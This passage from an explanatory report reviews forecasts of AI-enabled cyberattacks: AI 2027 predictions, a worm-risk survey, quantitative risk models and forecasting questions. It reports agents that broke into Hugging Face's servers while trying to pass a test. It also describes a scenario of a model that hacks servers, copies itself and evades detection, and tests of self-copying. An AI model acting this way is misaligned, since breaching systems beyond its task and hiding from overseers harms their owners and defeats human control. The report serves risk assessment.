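| January 2027 | A newer model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection | Not yet due; agents had broken into servers, and models had completed some of the other steps in tests |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal that model's weights | Not yet due; no public evidence of a comparable theft in the cases covered here |
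| February 2027 | The US president orders cyberattacks on a Chinese AI company, which do little serious damage | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | US officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless in cyberwar | Not yet due |

The first prediction was right that hacking ability would arise from general training in coding and using tools, without a company setting out to build a hacker. But "good hacker" is a loose standard, and the best agents in the 2025 CVE-Bench tests still failed to exploit most of the flaws.

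The January 2027 prediction is about an ability found in testing, not an actual escape. Real agents met part of the description six months early, when they broke into Hugging Face's servers and ran commands there. But they did not install copies of their model, and Hugging Face detected them within days. AISI's tests of copying and survival used simplified versions of the steps, so they do not show that agents can do either outside a test.

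In early 2026 Kokotajlo's team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but the quantities the team could measure had progressed only roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, developments dated January 2027 would arrive around December 2027. This estimate is too crude to apply to hacking, because the grade covers AI progress generally and Mythos Preview was later about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend.

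Critics have also disputed the reasoning behind the dates. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that one version of the scenario's forecasting model predicted superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of how capable current systems were. If so, the model's early dates depended more on its assumed curve than on the data. The objection does not directly affect the predictions about theft or cyberattacks, which rest on judgements about what governments want and how well companies protect their systems.

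### What a scenario can and can't show

Writing out a sequence of events forces authors to check that each step makes the next one possible. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights because OpenBrain's model is valuable and its security cannot yet stop a state. The American retaliation does little because the Chinese company has isolated its computers from outside networks. Readers can dispute either step more easily than a general claim that AI will "increase the threat".

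Events also happened in a different order from the scenario. In the scenario, a developer discovers that its model could escape before anyone steals it, and the developer's own agents carry out no major attack on an outside company during 2026. In reality, such an attack happened first, by agents looking for ways to pass a test. A security plan based on the scenario would have focused mainly on keeping out foreign spies, but after July it would also have needed to contain the company's own agents.

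Stealing a model may matter less for hacking than the scenario suggests. Vapor Panda attacked governments with models that anyone could download, and open models were only months behind the best closed ones. A state that stole a leading model would gain those months and the model's other capabilities, but it could run a large campaign without stealing one.

A scenario can't show how likely its events are, and detail can make an unlikely story more convincing. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so a story of ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones happened, has an 11% chance of coming true. Removing steps would make the story more likely but probably less vivid.

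Kokotajlo and his colleagues later clarified that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability. If 2027 had a 20% chance and each of the next eight years had a 10% chance, 2027 would be the most likely year, but AGI would have an 80% chance of arriving later.

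## Expert surveys, forecasting questions and risk models

The NCSC attaches probabilities to its forecasts but rarely says how much damage an attack would have to do to count. Other researchers have tried to estimate both probability and damage by surveying experts and practised forecasters, building models that turn the answers into expected losses, and posting questions, with rules for settling them, on forecasting sites. These methods all produce numbers, so contradictions between their results are easy to find.

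### How likely is a ten-billion-dollar worm?

The most detailed forecast, by Halstead and Righetti, concerns worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people, including cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters answered. A second round the following December and January drew 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts.

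The survey centred on elite exploits, which Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to a destructive worm. An elite exploit must give at least administrator privileges and work on more than 10 million systems. They estimate that one costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop. They asked how the risk would change if AI allowed a quarter of individual professional hackers to write one in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

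Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The yearly chance that a class releases a destructive worm is:

p = W × E × R

*W* is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would be willing to release such a worm. *E* is the chance that an attacker in the class can develop an elite exploit, and *R* is the chance that the attacker can do the rest of the work. The chance that at least one class attacks is then:

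P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying *P* by the damage from one worm gives the expected yearly damage. Each cell in the next table shows the median estimates of the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

| Attacker | Willing (*W*) | Can write an elite exploit (*E*) | Can do the rest (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
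| Individual professional | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| State team of 100 | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

The experts' medians imply that the strongest states have a 0.35 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 32% chance of releasing a worm in a given year. The weaker states have an 8% chance and the other classes have almost none, for a combined chance of 38%.

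The three groups disagree most about whether a team of ten, such as a well-known criminal gang, would release a destructive worm. Halstead and Righetti put the chance at 4% because worms attract attention that criminals prefer to avoid. The gang behind Conficker never used its millions of infected machines for a major attack, apparently to avoid attention. Worms have also been a poor way to make money. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korea recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. The superforecasters put the chance at 90%, which implies that they expect at least one such team to release a worm despite these drawbacks.

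### What removing the bottleneck does

We can use the same formula to see how much difference better exploits could make. The next table first uses the median answers unchanged, then sets *E* to 100% for every class, as if someone had published an elite exploit for anyone to use. It assumes each worm does $10 billion of damage.

| | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a worm | 4% | 38% | 26% |
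| Same, if everyone had an elite exploit | 15% | 56% | 60% |
| Expected yearly damage | $0.4 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Same, if everyone had an elite exploit | $1.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion |

This calculation simplifies the method of Halstead and Righetti, who ran simulations over the full range of answers, using separate estimates for the AI scenario and assuming damages of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm. They found that the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. The simplified calculation gives increases of $1.1 billion to $3.4 billion, which is close enough to show where their result comes from.

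If exploits were free, the authors' estimate of the risk would nearly quadruple, while the experts' estimate would rise by only 50%. The experts attribute most of the existing risk to strong states, which can already write elite exploits. How much AI would increase the risk therefore depends on how much of today's risk comes from those states.

The experts' estimate of 38% a year is hard to reconcile with the historical record. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, and they estimate a yearly rate of about 13%. If the true chance were 38% a year, there would be only about a 1 in 50 chance of seeing two or fewer such worms in 17 years. Both worms used leaked exploits, and the formula has no term for leaks.

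The formula also treats each class as if it were one attacker, although the survey's estimate for individual professional hackers is 10,000 to 100,000 people. Suppose AI let 25% of them write elite exploits, and 8% could do the rest of the work. If the two skills were independent, 2% could do both. The chance that at least one willing hacker was able to attack would then be 18% if ten were willing and 87% if a hundred were. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

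The damage figure is uncertain too. Halstead and Righetti put the most trust in scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, in which a worm does $85 billion to $193 billion of damage. Extrapolating from WannaCry gives a much higher figure. Its infections doubled about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch took effect, and if the worm had kept up that pace for 13 more hours, with damage rising in proportion, the total would have reached $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because defenders would have had time to respond, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers.

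### The direct answers, and what happened in 2026

In the first round, Halstead and Righetti also asked for the overall risk in 2026 without breaking it into parts.

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| Same, if the AI capability were widely available | 41% | 15% |
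| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Same, if the AI capability were widely available | $67 billion | $33 billion |

So the estimated chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. The experts' tripling doesn't fit their answers about the separate parts, which implied an increase of at most about 50%, even if everybody had an elite exploit. The answers need not match exactly, because different people answered the two rounds and the direct question covered only the largest worms. With only four experts in the second round, one unusual opinion could also account for much of the difference.

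Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Very unlikely disasters probably explain part of the excess. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. If the damage were $3 trillion, that chance alone would add nearly $3 billion to the expected total. The same expert's 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $200 million. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the chance of an extreme disaster is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, a difference few people can judge reliably.

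By early December there was no public sign of a $10 billion worm in 2026, but this is very little evidence for or against the forecasts. The 41% and 15% forecasts applied only if the AI capability was widely available, and Halstead and Righetti judged in July that it was not, because nobody had released a model like Claude Mythos without strong safeguards. The 12% and 5% forecasts applied only if AI stopped improving, which it did not. Even if it had, a year without such a worm would favour the superforecasters' 5% over the experts' 12% by only about 1.08 to 1.

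The respondents' forecasts of when AI would gain the capability are easier to judge. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary (the main text gives 2032 and 2030). Halstead and Righetti say these dates now look conservative. They could not rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already meet the standard if anyone could download it without safeguards.

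The survey also asked about giving selected defenders an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but several respondents doubted that four months was long enough to find and fix so many flaws. Halstead and Righetti think better AI would raise the risk most in the first two weeks to three months after release, before most users had installed the new fixes.

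Halstead and Righetti considered only worms that cannot change their own code after release, so their estimates cover AI helping someone to build a worm like those of 2017. They acknowledge that adaptive worms, or worms that combine several weaker exploits, might become possible sooner. The estimates do not include the additional risk of a worm run by an AI agent that finds new ways into systems as it spreads.

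### From test scores to expected damage

The worm study assumes that AI gains one ability and asks what would follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect harm to the scores that developers actually publish. They built nine models of attacks that people carry out with AI, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies four factors:

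yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, expected harm would rise to about $253 million, or five times as much. Modest help from AI at every point can therefore greatly increase the total. Estimation errors multiply in the same way, so if experts estimate each factor 50% too high, their total will also be about five times too high.

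Murray and colleagues first used threat reports and past cases to estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave ranges as well as single values, and a computer drew from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

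Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They agreed much more closely on the chance of success, which can't exceed 100%, than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage, which have no such limit. Their answers also spread further apart as the test tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI.

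Asking nine experts about every factor in nine models would take a lot of time, so Murray and colleagues also had language models play the experts. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes the instructions. Each simulated expert gets a professional profile and is told that it is world class, that the date is June 2025, and that it has been overconfident in the past.

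The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were close to those of the human experts. Their estimates of the other factors and of total risk were lower, and the gap was wider for more capable AI systems. They also expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, despite the warning about overconfidence. Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence, because they are the same language model with different profiles and so share the same training. Murray and colleagues had a human expert check for implausible values, but one reviewer can't replace nine separate estimates for each model.

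The AI systems of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Across all nine models, no single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. This fits the earlier argument that attackers gain from making both more attempts and better ones, but it isn't independent confirmation, because experts and language models with the same beliefs supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

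Like time horizons, the method depends on tests that AI systems sometimes fail. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk up to the point where AI reliably solves every task in both tests, and find that the risk at that point would be significantly higher than in 2025. Beyond that point, two models with perfect scores would get the same risk estimate even if one could take over a defended network and the other could not. New tests would require new expert estimates.

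### What larger panels expect

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about risks much broader than cyber threats. In one question from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

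The event could happen without any hacking. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. If we value a life at $10 million, the threshold of 50 deaths equals $500 million, which is only 1/200 of the damage threshold. A single train crash caused by faulty AI software could meet the death threshold, so the 62% is mostly not a forecast of a global cyberattack.

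Assuming the event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median probability that it happens by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

In the FRI question closest to AI hacking, experts forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert expects $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

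The median expert expected reported losses to reach $70 billion by 2031 in a scenario where AI rivals the best humans at everything. That requires growth of about 22% a year, slower than the increase of about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Respondents attributed much of the increase to deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which doesn't require finding a flaw in software.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 AI experts, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage or caused a global collapse of democracy.

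"Weapons and cyberattacks" was among the five most severe risks. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. But the category covers everything from malicious software to biological weapons, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the concern was about hacking. Another category, dangerous capabilities, includes AI systems that are good at hacking or at spreading copies of themselves. It covers harm with or without human intent. The experts gave it a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new safeguards were introduced.

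Together, these probabilities are very high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%. The categories overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but no less than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

FRI's experts gave a probability of about 16%, over a similar period, to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The estimates may differ partly because the Delphi study includes political harms, and partly because it uses means, which a few very high answers can raise, while FRI uses medians. The two groups also contained different people. Many of the Delphi participants co-wrote the paper, and people who volunteer for a long study of AI risks may worry about those risks more than most people do.

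Sarma and colleagues describe the same problems in surveys about AGI: the answers depend on which experts are asked and how the question is framed, and nobody has a track record. In 2022 the median AI researcher gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. Because the typical answer changed by 13 years in one year, its exact value is not very informative.

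### Two forecasts that can be checked

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus avoid some of these problems because each question has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. In May 2023, Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion would happen in a G20 country before 2025 and be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

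The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had a much lower threshold. An attack on critical infrastructure in any of 19 countries could qualify if it caused a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss. The question opened on 19 December 2025 with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4%, and the site resolved the question as No.

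Forecasters gave low probabilities to both events and neither happened, but two questions are too few to tell whether the forecasts were skilful or just cautious. Someone who had given each event a 20% chance would have put the chance of neither happening at 64%. The 4% was also the last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any time was left for an attack.

Both questions closed before the attacks of autumn 2026. Forecasters who assumed little would change would have done well on both, but that assumption is least useful just before a large change.

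Other Metaculus questions had much higher probabilities in late 2025. Users gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. FRI's experts gave 16% for about the same period, even though their question had lower thresholds for both deaths and damage. An 11% forecast for a blackout in the United States before 2028 doesn't directly measure the risk of this scenario, because the question is about cyberattacks that target AI systems, and the attackers could be people using ordinary tools.

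### How wording decides the outcome

To count under the RAND Forecasting Initiative question, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be linked to a state, and disrupt infrastructure. The AI requirement was easy to meet, since an attack could qualify if it used emails written by AI or if credible reports called it "AI-assisted". The other requirements were stricter and excluded pure espionage and outages caused only by defenders shutting systems down as a precaution.

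Judging by the public evidence, none of the main cases after the deadline would clearly have produced a Yes under these rules, even if the deadline had been later.

| Case in 2026 | AI involved? | Linked to a state? | Disruption that counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | Yes | Yes, according to CrowdStrike | None reported, since the purpose was espionage |
| UK welfare and pensions department | Yes, according to the prime minister | Nobody named | Possibly, unless defenders caused the outage |
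| Canada's export permit system | Apparently | Nobody named | Possibly, with the same doubt |
| European Commission | Yes, according to the Commission | Nobody named | No: defenders shut the applications down, and the EU is not one of the 19 countries |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No, they were OpenAI's own agents | No, because a site for AI models is not on the list of infrastructure |

In the British case, the answer would change to Yes if a large security company linked the attack to a state-backed group and investigators found that the attackers had caused the outage. Such findings often take months, so a question with a short deadline may resolve as No only because investigators haven't finished.

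"Attributed to" also excludes the most worrying version of the scenario, an attack by agents that nobody directed. Such an attack has no state behind it, so the question would resolve as No even if half a country lost power. It could resolve as Yes for a clumsy attack in which government hackers used a chatbot only to write one email, if the attack closed a port for an afternoon. A probability for this question is therefore a poor measure of the danger from autonomous AI.

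The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar experience with a question about governments. The median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The forecasters had largely anticipated what governments might want to do, but the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

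### A forecast of the whole scenario

None of these forecasts covers the whole scenario. In the worm survey, AI finds flaws and builds exploits, but a person still designs and releases the worm. Murray and colleagues model attacks that people choose to launch. The FRI and Delphi surveys cover damage from many causes, and the NCSC calls fully automated attacks "unlikely" but sets no damage threshold.

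A global AI cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would count as an AI-driven event under FRI's definition, so anyone who gives such an event a 16% chance by 2031 can't consistently give the attack more than 16%. They should give it much less if most of the 16% comes from accidents and smaller attacks. This limit doesn't apply to an attack that does $10 billion of damage and kills nobody.

A direct forecasting question would have to define every part of the scenario. It might ask whether, before 2031, AI agents will break into organisations in 20 countries within a month and do at least $10 billion of damage. The agents would have to use at least one previously unknown flaw, and no person could choose targets or approve steps after the launch. To settle the question, investigators would need the agents' records and an agreed method for adding up the losses. Asking forecasters about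 each part separately, assuming the earlier parts had happened, would show which part they doubt most.
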